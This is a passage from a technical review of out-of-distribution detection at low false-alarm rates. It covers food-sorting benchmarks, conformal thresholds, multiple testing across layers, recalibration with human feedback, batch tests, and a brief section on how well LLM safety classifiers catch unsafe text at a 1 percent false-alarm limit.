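The Gram detector's lead on near-OOD data is surprising because its designers had found it weak on near-OOD photographs. It responds to texture, which may make it well suited to foods, since they often differ more in surface and colour than in shape, and the constant background removes most other variation. However, on the Almond task with a ResNet-18 at 5 percent false alarms, it missed 93 percent of rye flakes, which is understandable, but also 91 percent of wood pellets and 58 percent of cigarette butts, which is strange.

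### How far the sorting results carry over

The ranking depends on the kind of image. Krumpl and colleagues compared their AUROCs with published ones for ImageNet and found that detectors based on features led on the sorting images, whereas methods that reshape activations, such as ASH, led on ImageNet. They suggest that uniform images of single objects give tighter classes. By their measure, the distance between classes was 3.7 times the spread within them for the Food-grade task, compared with 1.3 times for ImageNet. The first figure comes from a ResNet-18 and the second from a ResNet-50, so the network could account for some of the difference.

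The ranking also changed within Food-grade, a dataset with 324 classes, where reshaping methods began to beat the Mahalanobis score, nearest neighbours and ViM. Lowering the false-alarm limit from 5 to 1 percent raised the average miss rate by 14 percentage points for the ResNet-18 and by 19 for the transformer.

Eight of the 22 detectors, including ODIN, ReAct and nearest neighbours, have settings that Krumpl and colleagues tuned with 10,000 OOD images. These images came from six non-food classes that they had removed from the far-OOD test set. The objects were new at test time, but the camera, the background and the broad category were the same. ODIN's results fit the suspicion that this helped:

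| OOD category | ODIN, detected at 1% | Mahalanobis, detected at 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Near | 34% | 32% |
| Far | 48% | 42% |
| Extreme | 59% | 64% |
| Synthetic | 60% | 67% |

ODIN's largest lead over the Mahalanobis score was on far-OOD images, the category used to tune ODIN. The Mahalanobis score had no settings to tune. Tuning may have helped ODIN on these images, but a difference of a few points is weak evidence when results vary this much between networks.

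Measuring detection at 1 percent also takes many normal images. Krumpl and colleagues call their dataset the first that is large enough. The claim is reasonable for the Kernels task, where about 1,044 false alarms set the threshold and chance would change that number by about 3 percent. The Almond task has fewer normal test images than CIFAR-10, so only 27 false alarms set the threshold, and chance would change that number by about 19 percent.

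Krumpl and colleagues tested larger networks on the Almond task at 5 percent false alarms, and these still missed many near-OOD images. The best combination of network and detector, a pretrained ConvNeXt with ViM, missed 23 percent. With two vision transformers, ViM missed 53 and 57 percent. CLIP, which learned to match pictures with captions, classified only 35 percent of the normal images correctly without training on the task, even after the researchers improved the text descriptions of the classes. The two detectors that use CLIP in this way missed at least 98 percent of OOD images on average, presumably because it had seen few pictures of this kind.

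### Estimating the 1 percent point from other results

Most papers stop at 5 percent. A stricter limit can only lower the detection rate, so a published FPR95 gives an upper bound on detection at 1 percent. With equal-variance Gaussian scores, we can also estimate the value itself. If $t_5$ is the detection rate at 5 percent false alarms, the rate at 1 percent is

$$t_1 = \Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(t_5) - 0.68\big)$$

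where 0.68 is the distance between the two thresholds. Müller and Hein's best detector caught 81.6 percent of NINCO images at 5 percent false alarms, which gives an estimate of 59 percent at 1 percent.

Detectors do worse on *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026), which takes its OOD images from ImageNet's own validation set. At a 5 percent false-alarm rate, the lowest miss rate across 21 detectors and several classifiers was 64.4 percent. At a 1 percent false-alarm rate, therefore, none of these combinations can catch more than 35.6 percent of the OOD images, and the formula gives about 15 percent. The classifier EVA02-L had an average miss rate of 21 percent on other OOD datasets but 65 percent on this one.

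The formula gives a rough estimate. For near-OOD images on the sorting machine, it gives 12 percent for MSP, which matches the measured rate, but 30 percent for OpenMax, where the measured rate was 20 percent.

### How many alarms are real

An operator also needs to know what fraction of alarms will be genuine. This depends on how common OOD inputs are, which neither the detection rate nor the false-alarm rate reflects.

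Suppose one input in 1,000 is OOD, and the detector flags 50 percent of OOD inputs and 1 percent of normal ones. Of 100,000 inputs, 100 are OOD and 99,900 are normal. The detector flags 50 OOD inputs and 999 normal ones, so about 5 percent of the 1,049 alarms are real, and someone who checks every alarm will look at about 20 normal inputs for each OOD one.

In general, if a share $\pi$ of inputs is OOD, the detection rate is $t$ and the false-alarm rate is $\alpha$, the share of alarms that are real is

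$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi\, t}{\pi\, t + (1-\pi)\,\alpha}$$

| Share of inputs that are OOD | Detected | False-alarm rate | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 50% | 1% | 98% |
| 1 in 10 | 50% | 1% | 85% |
| 1 in 100 | 50% | 1% | 34% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 50% | 1% | 5% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 100% | 1% | 9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 22% | 0.1% | 18% |

The first row describes a test with equal numbers of normal and OOD images, where almost every flagged image is OOD. When OOD inputs are rare, detecting all of them raises precision only from 5 to 9 percent, because false alarms from the much larger group of normal inputs still outnumber the correct ones.

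Cutting false alarms helps more, but the detector then misses more OOD inputs. The last row uses the Gaussian model for a detector that catches half of the OOD inputs at a 1 percent false-alarm rate. At 0.1 percent, nearly one alarm in five is real, and the detector catches 22 of the 100 OOD inputs instead of 50. Whether this is better depends on how much harm a miss does compared with a wasted check. On a food sorting line, low precision may be quite acceptable, because nobody checks each alarm and the only loss from a false alarm is the discarded food.

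### Measures for the low end of the curve

The simplest measure for a strict false-alarm limit is the detection rate at that limit. Urrea-Castaño and colleagues call this TPRN, the true-positive rate at N percent false positives, with OOD inputs as the positive class, and report it at 5 percent. At 1 percent, it would be 100 percent minus the FPR99 of Krumpl and colleagues.

Two detectors compared at a single false-alarm rate might rank in the opposite order at a slightly different rate. One way around this is to average the detection rate over a range of low false-alarm rates. In *FAIR Universe Weak Lensing ML Uncertainty Challenge*, Dai, Chang and colleagues (2026) do this for a cosmology competition. The data are simulated maps of weak gravitational lensing, the slight distortion of distant galaxies' shapes by the gravity of matter in front of them. Entrants had until October 2026 to build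 a score that flags maps simulated with different physics. They received about 26,000 normal maps and no OOD examples.

The competition score is the average detection rate at 100 false-alarm rates between 0.1 and 5 percent:

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{100}\sum_{i=1}^{100} \text{TPR}(\text{FPR}_i)$$

The rates are evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, so the step from 0.1 to 0.2 percent counts as much as the step from 1 to 2 percent. About 59 percent of the weight falls below 1 percent, compared with 18 percent for even spacing on a linear scale. Dai and colleagues chose the range to match the significance levels that scientists use, from 5 percent, which is weak evidence, to 0.1 percent, which corresponds to roughly three standard deviations.

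A perfect detector scores 1 and random guessing scores 0.0128. The organizers' own three methods scored as follows:

| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Power spectrum, which measures how clumpy matter is at each scale | 0.2143 |
| Autoencoder, a network that compresses and rebuilds each map | 0.1307 |
| Convolutional network's estimates of two cosmological parameters | 0.1053 |

The best of the three baselines scored 0.21, meaning it caught only about a fifth of the altered maps on average in this range. In the equal-variance Gaussian model, that score corresponds to an AUROC of roughly 86 percent, and an AUROC of 95 percent would give a score of about 0.46.

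The power-spectrum and convolutional-network methods measure different things on a map, but both use the squared Mahalanobis distance between those measurements and the predictions of the best-fitting cosmological model. The convolutional network was much better than the power spectrum at the separate task of estimating the two parameters, scoring 8.7 to 4.6, but it was the weaker detector. Reducing a map to two numbers suited to parameter estimation can discard the evidence that the map is unusual, much as an X-ray classifier can discard the evidence of a pacemaker.

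Another common measure is the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR), which averages precision over different detection rates. *What Information Matters?* (2026) recommends it when OOD inputs are rare, because the AUROC can then overstate performance. This advice holds only if the share of OOD inputs in the test set is about the same as in real use. In the base-rate example, the detector's precision was 98 percent on a balanced test but 5 percent when one input in 1,000 was OOD. *Out-of-Distribution Detection on Graphs* (2025) therefore reports the AUPR separately for each share of OOD inputs.

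A detector can also have a high AUPR and still miss many OOD images. Liu and colleagues reported an AUPR of 97.2 percent for MSP on Textures, but MSP missed 59.3 percent of the OOD images at a false-alarm rate of 5 percent.

Humblot-Renaux and colleagues proposed the area under the threshold curve (AUTC) to reward a clear gap between normal and OOD scores. With anomaly scores scaled to run from 0 to 1, it averages the false-alarm rate and the miss rate over all thresholds. The average false-alarm rate equals the mean normal score, and the average miss rate equals one minus the mean OOD score, so

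$$\text{AUTC} = \frac{1 - (\bar S_{\text{ood}} - \bar S_{\text{id}})}{2}$$

and lower values are better. This addresses the objection that the AUROC ignores the size of the gap, but it is no help with a strict limit, because it depends only on the two means. In the first section's example with ten normal and ten OOD images, the AUTC is 0.356. Raising the highest normal score to 0.89, which leaves no OOD image detectable without false alarms, changes it only to 0.367.

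Open-set classifiers label known inputs and reject unknown ones. Research on them also reports results at a "false-positive rate" of 1 percent, but there the term means the share of unknown inputs that the classifier accepts. *Open Set Medical Diagnosis* (2019) pairs this rate with the share of known inputs that the classifier both accepts and labels correctly.

In *Large-Scale Open-Set Classification Protocols for ImageNet* (2022), an ordinary softmax classifier labelled 67.8 percent of known images correctly on one of three tests when it accepted every image, but only 32.6 percent when it could accept at most 1 percent of unknown images. To meet that limit, it had to reject at least 35 percent of the known images, which count as false alarms here.

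### The same problem in language-model classifiers

A change to a classifier can improve its average performance and still hurt detection at 1 percent. *Reasoning's Razor* (Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) shows this for classifiers built from language models that flag unsafe text or answers that the supplied documents don't support. These classifiers face the same false-alarm limit as OOD detectors, because a filter that blocks many harmless requests will drive users away. They are not OOD detectors themselves, since their training includes examples of both the text they should flag and the text they should allow.

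Chegini and colleagues tested each model both with and without writing out its reasoning before answering. Reasoning generally raised accuracy, but for a fine-tuned safety classifier it reduced the share of unsafe texts caught from 40.0 to 13.8 percent when at most 1 percent of safe texts could be flagged. At its default threshold, the reasoning version caught 76.9 percent of unsafe texts but also flagged 15.3 percent of safe ones.

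| Setting, with reasoning | Unsafe texts caught |
|---|---|
| Default threshold, 15.3% false alarms | 76.9% |
| 5% false alarms | 46.0% |
| 3% false alarms | 32.2% |
| 1% false alarms | 13.8% |

The cause was overconfidence. With reasoning, most scores were close to 0 or 1, including those of wrong answers. In one example, the estimated probability that a harmless message was unsafe rose from 9 to 99 percent as the model wrote its reasoning. Such a message scores as high as an unsafe one, so a threshold strict enough to let it pass also lets unsafe texts through. On two of the nine safety test sets, the reasoning version caught no unsafe texts at the 1 percent false-alarm limit.

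Asking the models to state their confidence in words, instead of reading it from their output probabilities, worked even worse, and on several test sets it also caught no out-of-distribution inputs at the 1 percent false-alarm limit. Combining the scores from the direct and reasoning versions kept most of the benefit of each.

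## Setting and keeping a 1 percent threshold in use

To hold false alarms to 1 percent, an operator needs the score that only 1 percent of normal inputs exceed. For the Mahalanobis score, the Gaussian model seems to give this threshold without any data. Under this model, with 512 features, the squared distance of a normal image would follow a chi-squared distribution with 512 degrees of freedom, and only 1 percent of such distances exceed about 589.

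Real features don't fit the model closely enough for this. The predicted squared distances cluster so tightly around 512 that a small error in scale changes the false-alarm rate a lot. If the squared distances of new normal images are 10 percent larger than the model predicts, 23 percent of the images exceed 589. Heavy tails, like those Müller and Hein found in two ImageNet transformers, can also raise the false-alarm rate.

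In *KS(conf)*, Sun and Lampert (2018) saw the same kind of failure with a different score, the average confidence over a batch of images. Thresholds set by assuming that this average is Gaussian often raised more false alarms than intended, especially for small batches. Thresholds set by repeatedly drawing batches from held-out images kept false alarms to the intended rate.

The threshold has to be set on held-out images, because training images tend to lie closer to the class means than new images do and would make the threshold too low.

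### The conformal rule

A better method is to rank each new input among held-out normal inputs. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, analyse the standard way to do this. With $n$ held-out normal inputs $x_1, \dots, x_n$ and an anomaly score $S$, the conformal p-value of a new input $x$ is

$$p(x) = \frac{1 + \#\{i : S(x_i) \ge S(x)\}}{n+1}$$

and the detector raises an alarm if $p(x) \le 0.01$. With 999 held-out images, that happens when at most nine of them score at least as high as the new one. In effect, the threshold is the tenth-highest held-out score.

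If the new image is normal and comes from the same source as the held-out ones, it is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking. Its chance of landing in the top ten is therefore 1 percent. This holds for any score, whatever its distribution, and tied scores only make alarms rarer.

It requires the new normal inputs to be exchangeable with the held-out ones, meaning every ordering of the combined set is equally likely. Exchangeability fails if the held-out images helped train the network or choose the detector's settings, or if they came from a camera the operator has since replaced.

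With $n$ held-out images, the smallest possible p-value is $1/(n+1)$, so the rule can raise an alarm only if $n$ is at least 99. With exactly 99, an image raises an alarm only if it outscores all of them.

The rule limits false alarms but does not guarantee any particular detection rate. A detector that assigned random scores would meet the limit and catch only 1 percent of OOD inputs. The limit also applies to normal inputs as a whole, not to each class. If all the false alarms fall on a class that makes up 5 percent of normal inputs, the detector flags 20 percent of that class.

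### Error from a limited sample

The 1 percent guarantee is an average over all the sets of held-out images that the operator might have drawn. The operator has only one set, and if its threshold happens to be too low, it stays too low for every later input. For scores without ties, Bates and colleagues give the exact distribution of the resulting false-alarm rate, a known result from earlier work:

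$$\text{false-alarm rate} \sim \text{Beta}(\ell,\; n+1-\ell), \qquad \ell = \lfloor 0.01\,(n+1) \rfloor$$

| Held-out normal images | Average rate | Standard deviation | Chance of a rate above 1.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | 1% | 0.99 points | 22% |
| 999 | 1% | 0.31 points | 7% |
| 9,999 | 1% | 0.10 points | under 0.01% |

The sorting-machine dataset of Krumpl and colleagues provides examples of realistic validation set sizes. Its Almond task has about 1,300 normal validation images, which gives a 1 percent false-alarm rate a standard deviation of 0.28 percentage points. The Kernels task has about 52,100, which reduces the standard deviation to 0.04 points.

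An operator who wants to be fairly sure of staying below 1 percent with one particular held-out set has to use a stricter cut-off. With 1,000 held-out images, flagging a new image only when at most five of them score as high keeps the false-alarm rate below 1 percent with 93 percent probability, according to the same distribution. The average rate is then only 0.6 percent, so the detector also misses more OOD inputs. With 10,000 held-out images this loss is much smaller, because the cut-off can allow an average rate of about 0.87 percent and still give at least 90 percent certainty.

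Bates and colleagues also construct adjusted p-values that are valid at every threshold at once, with a chosen probability. With 1,000 held-out images and a probability of 90 percent, their method flags a new image at the 1 percent limit only if at most three held-out images score as high, which is stricter than a single fixed limit requires.

Limited samples affect benchmark results too. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Should Use Conformal Prediction (and Vice-versa?)* (2024) corrected AUROCs for the finite number of test images, which lowered them by about one point. For MSP on CIFAR-10's near-OOD data, the AUROC fell from 87.7 to 86.8 percent.

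### Combining several layers

A detector that tests several layers separately gets several chances to raise a false alarm. If ten layers each flag 1 percent of normal images independently, the share flagged by at least one is

$$1 - 0.99^{10} = 9.6\%$$

If each of ten layers flags 1 percent of normal images, the share flagged by at least one layer could be anywhere from 1 to 10 percent, because the layers are not independent. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the limit by the number of tests. Each layer may then flag only 0.1 percent of normal images, which keeps the total within 1 percent however the layers depend on one another.

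Testing only the sum of the scores avoids the problem, but the sum can hide an anomaly. If an OOD input raises one score by a standard deviation and lowers another by the same amount, the sum doesn't change and the detector misses the input.

Magesh, Veeravalli and colleagues (2022), in *Multiple Testing Framework for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, instead compute a conformal p-value for each of $K$ scores and sort them from smallest to largest, $p_{(1)} \le \dots \le p_{(K)}$. For a 1 percent limit, the detector raises an alarm if, for any $i$,

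$$p_{(i)} \le \frac{0.01\, i}{K\,C}, \qquad C = (1+\varepsilon)\left(1 + \tfrac12 + \dots + \tfrac1K\right)$$

The sum in $C$ makes the limit hold however the scores depend on one another. The constant $\varepsilon$ adds a margin for the limited number of held-out images, so that with enough of them the limit holds for the operator's own set with high probability.

Ignoring $\varepsilon$, the cut-offs for ten scores run from 0.00034 for the smallest p-value to 0.0034 for the largest. If six layers have p-values of 0.002 and the others look ordinary, this rule raises an alarm and Bonferroni does not. If only one layer is unusual, with a p-value of 0.0005, Bonferroni raises an alarm and this rule does not. Because the smallest cut-off is so low, an operator using $\varepsilon = 1$ needs nearly 5,900 held-out images before a single layer can trigger an alarm by itself.

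Magesh and colleagues combined 11 scores from a ResNet-34 trained on CIFAR-10: Mahalanobis and Gram scores from five layers each, and the energy. They measured detection on SVHN, LSUN, ImageNet and iSUN images at a false-alarm rate of 10 percent, ten times the limit considered here:

| Detector | Lowest detection rate | Highest detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Energy | 73.2% | 81.2% |
| Mahalanobis, penultimate features | 82.8% | 91.0% |
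| Gram matrices, all layers added | 92.3% | 96.0% |
| All 11 scores, alarm if at least half are unusual | 81.1% | 91.3% |
| All 11 scores, Bonferroni | 95.9% | 97.0% |
| All 11 scores, Magesh and colleagues' rule | 97.0% | 98.0% |

The combination's main advantage is consistency, because different layers detected different datasets. It beats Bonferroni by only about one point here, but by 3.4 points for SVHN images on a DenseNet. The method isn't fitted to OOD images, so it avoids the inflation that Lee and Kang measured in fitted combinations of scores.

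The results were weaker with CIFAR-100 as the normal data. On a DenseNet, the combination of Mahalanobis and Gram scores detected 70.8 percent of SVHN images, while the Gram detector alone detected 77.9 percent. Magesh and colleagues did not test CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, a standard near-OOD pair. They took the 5,000 calibration images from the training set and did not use them to compute the class means and covariances, but the networks had presumably trained on them. The measured false-alarm rates were still within the bound in the settings they checked.

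The rule adapts the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which statisticians normally use across many inputs to limit the share of alarms that are false. Given $m$ new inputs and a limit $q$ on that share, the procedure finds the largest $i$ for which $p_{(i)} \le q\,i/m$ and flags the $i$ inputs with the smallest p-values. The p-values all depend on the same held-out images, but Bates and colleagues prove the limit still holds on average.

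This addresses the low precision of alarms when OOD inputs are rare, but it requires a large held-out set. Suppose one of 1,000 inputs is OOD, no other input looks suspicious, and at most 10 percent of alarms may be false. The procedure flags the OOD input only if its p-value is at most 0.0001. The operator would need at least 9,999 held-out images, and with exactly that many, the input would have to score higher than all of them.

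### Harmless changes that raise false alarms

Once a detector is in use, normal inputs rarely stay exchangeable with the held-out ones. A lens gets dirty, the lighting changes or a hospital buys a new scanner. The inputs are still normal because their classes are the same, but their scores can rise.

In the Gaussian model, a threshold set for a 1 percent false-alarm rate gives a rate of 3.4 percent if the scores of normal inputs rise by half a standard deviation. The rate is 9.2 percent if they rise by one standard deviation and 37 percent if they rise by two.

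Zhang and colleagues tested this kind of change in what they call full-spectrum detection. They added three sets of images to the standard ImageNet test images: ImageNet-C, with blur, noise and other corruptions; ImageNet-R, with drawings and other renditions; and ImageNet-V2, with new photographs of the same classes. They kept the OOD images the same. For most detectors, the near-OOD AUROC fell by more than ten points. The AUROC of MSP fell from 76.0 to 60.8 percent on near-OOD data and from 85.2 to 72.3 percent on far-OOD data.

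MSP did worse on the altered images than these averages suggest. The test had 45,000 ordinary images and about 50,000 altered ones, and the AUROC of a mixture is the weighted average of its parts, so the near-OOD AUROC on the altered images alone must have been about 47 percent. Drawings and blurred photographs of known classes got slightly more anomalous MSP scores, on average, than objects from unknown classes.

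Zhang and colleagues do not report false-alarm rates for these tests, but the Gaussian model gives an estimate. Both the near-OOD and far-OOD results imply that the altered images scored about 1.1 standard deviations higher than ordinary ones. A threshold with 1 percent false alarms on ordinary images would then flag about 11 percent of the altered ones.

*ImageNet-OOD* (2023) found that every detector it tested reacted to the corruptions in ImageNet-C. This sensitivity may even improve a detector's results on standard benchmarks. *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) reports that a score designed only to measure changes in low-level image statistics was nearly perfect on a classic benchmark that uses MNIST digits as normal data.

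It is debatable whether these alarms are a fault. In Zhang and colleagues' test, the network's accuracy fell from 76.2 to 54.4 percent when they added the altered images, which implies an accuracy of about 35 percent on the altered images alone. Many of the extra alarms would therefore have prevented a wrong answer. An operator who wants protection from all wrong answers may welcome them, but they still put the detector over a limit on how many normal inputs it may flag.

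Training on altered images reduces the problem somewhat. Zhang and colleagues got their best full-spectrum result on near-OOD data with AugMix, which trains the network on mixtures of randomly altered copies of each image. They combined it with SHE, which scores an image by comparing its features with a stored pattern for each class, and the AUROC rose from 61.2 to 69.7 percent.

### Recalibration and human feedback

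The direct way to handle a harmless change is to collect new images under the new conditions, have someone confirm that they are normal, and apply the conformal rule again. If the operator uses unchecked recent traffic and 1 percent of it is OOD, those images may account for most of the highest scores and push the threshold far too high.

Recalibrating the threshold restores the false-alarm rate but can make the detector miss most of the OOD images it used to catch. In the Gaussian model, MSP's near-OOD AUROC of 76 percent corresponds to catching about 9 percent of OOD images at the 1 percent limit. If all the normal images change as much as Zhang and colleagues' altered images did and the OOD images stay the same, the recalibrated detector catches fewer than 1 percent of the OOD images.

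Vishwakarma, Lin and Vinayak (2024), in *Taming False Positives in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Human Feedback*, adjust the threshold continually with labels from human experts. They treat normal inputs as positive, so the "false positives" in their title are OOD inputs that the detector accepts. Their method limits the miss rate, not the false-alarm rate. It works as follows:

1. At the start, every input goes to an expert.
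2. Once a threshold is in place, experts label every input that raises an alarm and a random 20 percent of those that the detector accepts.
3. The system estimates the miss rate at each possible threshold. An OOD input found among the accepted ones counts five times, because experts see only a fifth of them.
4. It adds a safety margin that shrinks as labelled OOD inputs accumulate, then picks the threshold with the fewest alarms whose estimated miss rate plus margin is at most 5 percent.

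Vishwakarma and colleagues prove that this keeps the miss rate within the limit with high probability if the distributions don't change. In their experiments, they used a smaller margin than the proof requires, with constants chosen by simulation, and the miss rate still stayed at or below 5 percent.

The main drawback is the wait for enough OOD examples. On simulated scores, the first usable threshold appeared after an average of 1,770 inputs when 20 percent were OOD and 14,167 when 2.5 percent were, which is about 354 OOD inputs in each case. If the same number is needed when only one input in 1,000 is OOD, experts would have to label about 354,000 inputs first.

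A limit on misses can also conflict with a limit on false alarms. The means of the simulated normal and OOD scores were 2.9 standard deviations apart, which gives an AUROC of about 98 percent. Even a threshold set exactly to miss 5 percent of OOD inputs would flag 11 percent of normal inputs. In the equal-variance Gaussian model, meeting both this limit and a 1 percent false-alarm limit requires an AUROC of about 99.75 percent.

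The method does not correct for harmless changes, because the miss rate depends only on the OOD inputs. If a new camera raises the scores of normal inputs, the threshold stays where it is and the experts receive more false alarms. When the OOD inputs change, the system adapts faster if it uses only the most recent labelled ones, but using fewer inputs widens the safety margin. *ASAT* (2025) extends the approach by adapting the score as well as the threshold.

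Experts can help monitor a 1 percent false-alarm limit by checking every alarm. If nearly all inputs are normal, 10,000 inputs should produce about 100 false alarms, with a standard deviation of about 10. A count of 150 would be strong evidence that the threshold no longer keeps the false-alarm rate at 1 percent.

### Testing batches

A change that affects many inputs is easier to see in a batch than in a single image. Sun and Lampert's KS(conf) uses the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares two distributions, to check whether the confidences in a batch still look normal. The operator first records the network's top probability on held-out normal images. For each later batch, the test finds the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions:

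$$D = \max_c \big|F_{\text{batch}}(c) - F_{\text{normal}}(c)\big|$$

where $F(c)$ is the share of images with a confidence of at most $c$. If the held-out set is much larger than the batch, the threshold for a false-alarm rate $\alpha$ and a batch of $m$ images is about

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\alpha)}{2m}}$$

At a 1 percent false-alarm rate, this is 0.16 for 100 images and 0.05 for 1,000. The rate applies to batches, so a system that tests batches of 1,000 images would raise an average of one false alarm per 100,000 normal images. A detector that flags 1 percent of single images would raise about 1,000 on the same 100,000 images.

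Sun and Lampert tested five ImageNet networks on batches of 1,000 images. Each batch contained only video frames or only images of one of ten unfamiliar animal classes. KS(conf), which applies a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to the networks' confidence scores, detected every batch. A simpler test for low average confidence missed every batch of bobcats, because all five networks were more confident about bobcats than about ordinary ImageNet images. KS(conf) caught them because it responds to any change in the distribution of confidence scores, including a rise.

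Waiting for a batch to fill causes a delay. A batch of 1,000 takes less than two minutes to fill at ten images per second, but three and a half days at one hospital scan every five minutes. By then, the system will already have labelled the early scans.

Batch tests can also barely detect rare OOD inputs. If one image in 1,000 is OOD, these images can shift the cumulative distribution by at most 0.001, and the threshold falls to that level only for batches of more than 2.6 million images. When a batch does raise an alarm, the operator still has to find the images responsible. Sun and Lampert selected ten images from the most overrepresented range of confidences, which gave a higher share of unfamiliar images than random selection. Selecting the ten images with the lowest confidence worked well for bats but did worse than chance for blue whales and bobcats.

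Another way to test a batch is to combine the conformal p-values of its images, but these all depend on the same held-out set, which can raise the false-alarm rate. Bates and colleagues show this for Fisher's method, which adds up the logarithms of the p-values. With large samples and a batch three times the size of the held-out set, a test meant to have 5 percent false alarms has 20.5 percent. Bates and colleagues also derive a correction.

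Harmless changes also set off batch tests. KS(conf) reliably detected blur, rotated images and swapped colour channels. It detected halved brightness with four of the five networks, but missed weak sensor noise with two and mirrored images with all five. This sensitivity makes the test a useful prompt to recalibrate, but a person has to look at the images first, because the confidences alone don't show whether the camera or the objects in front of it have changed.
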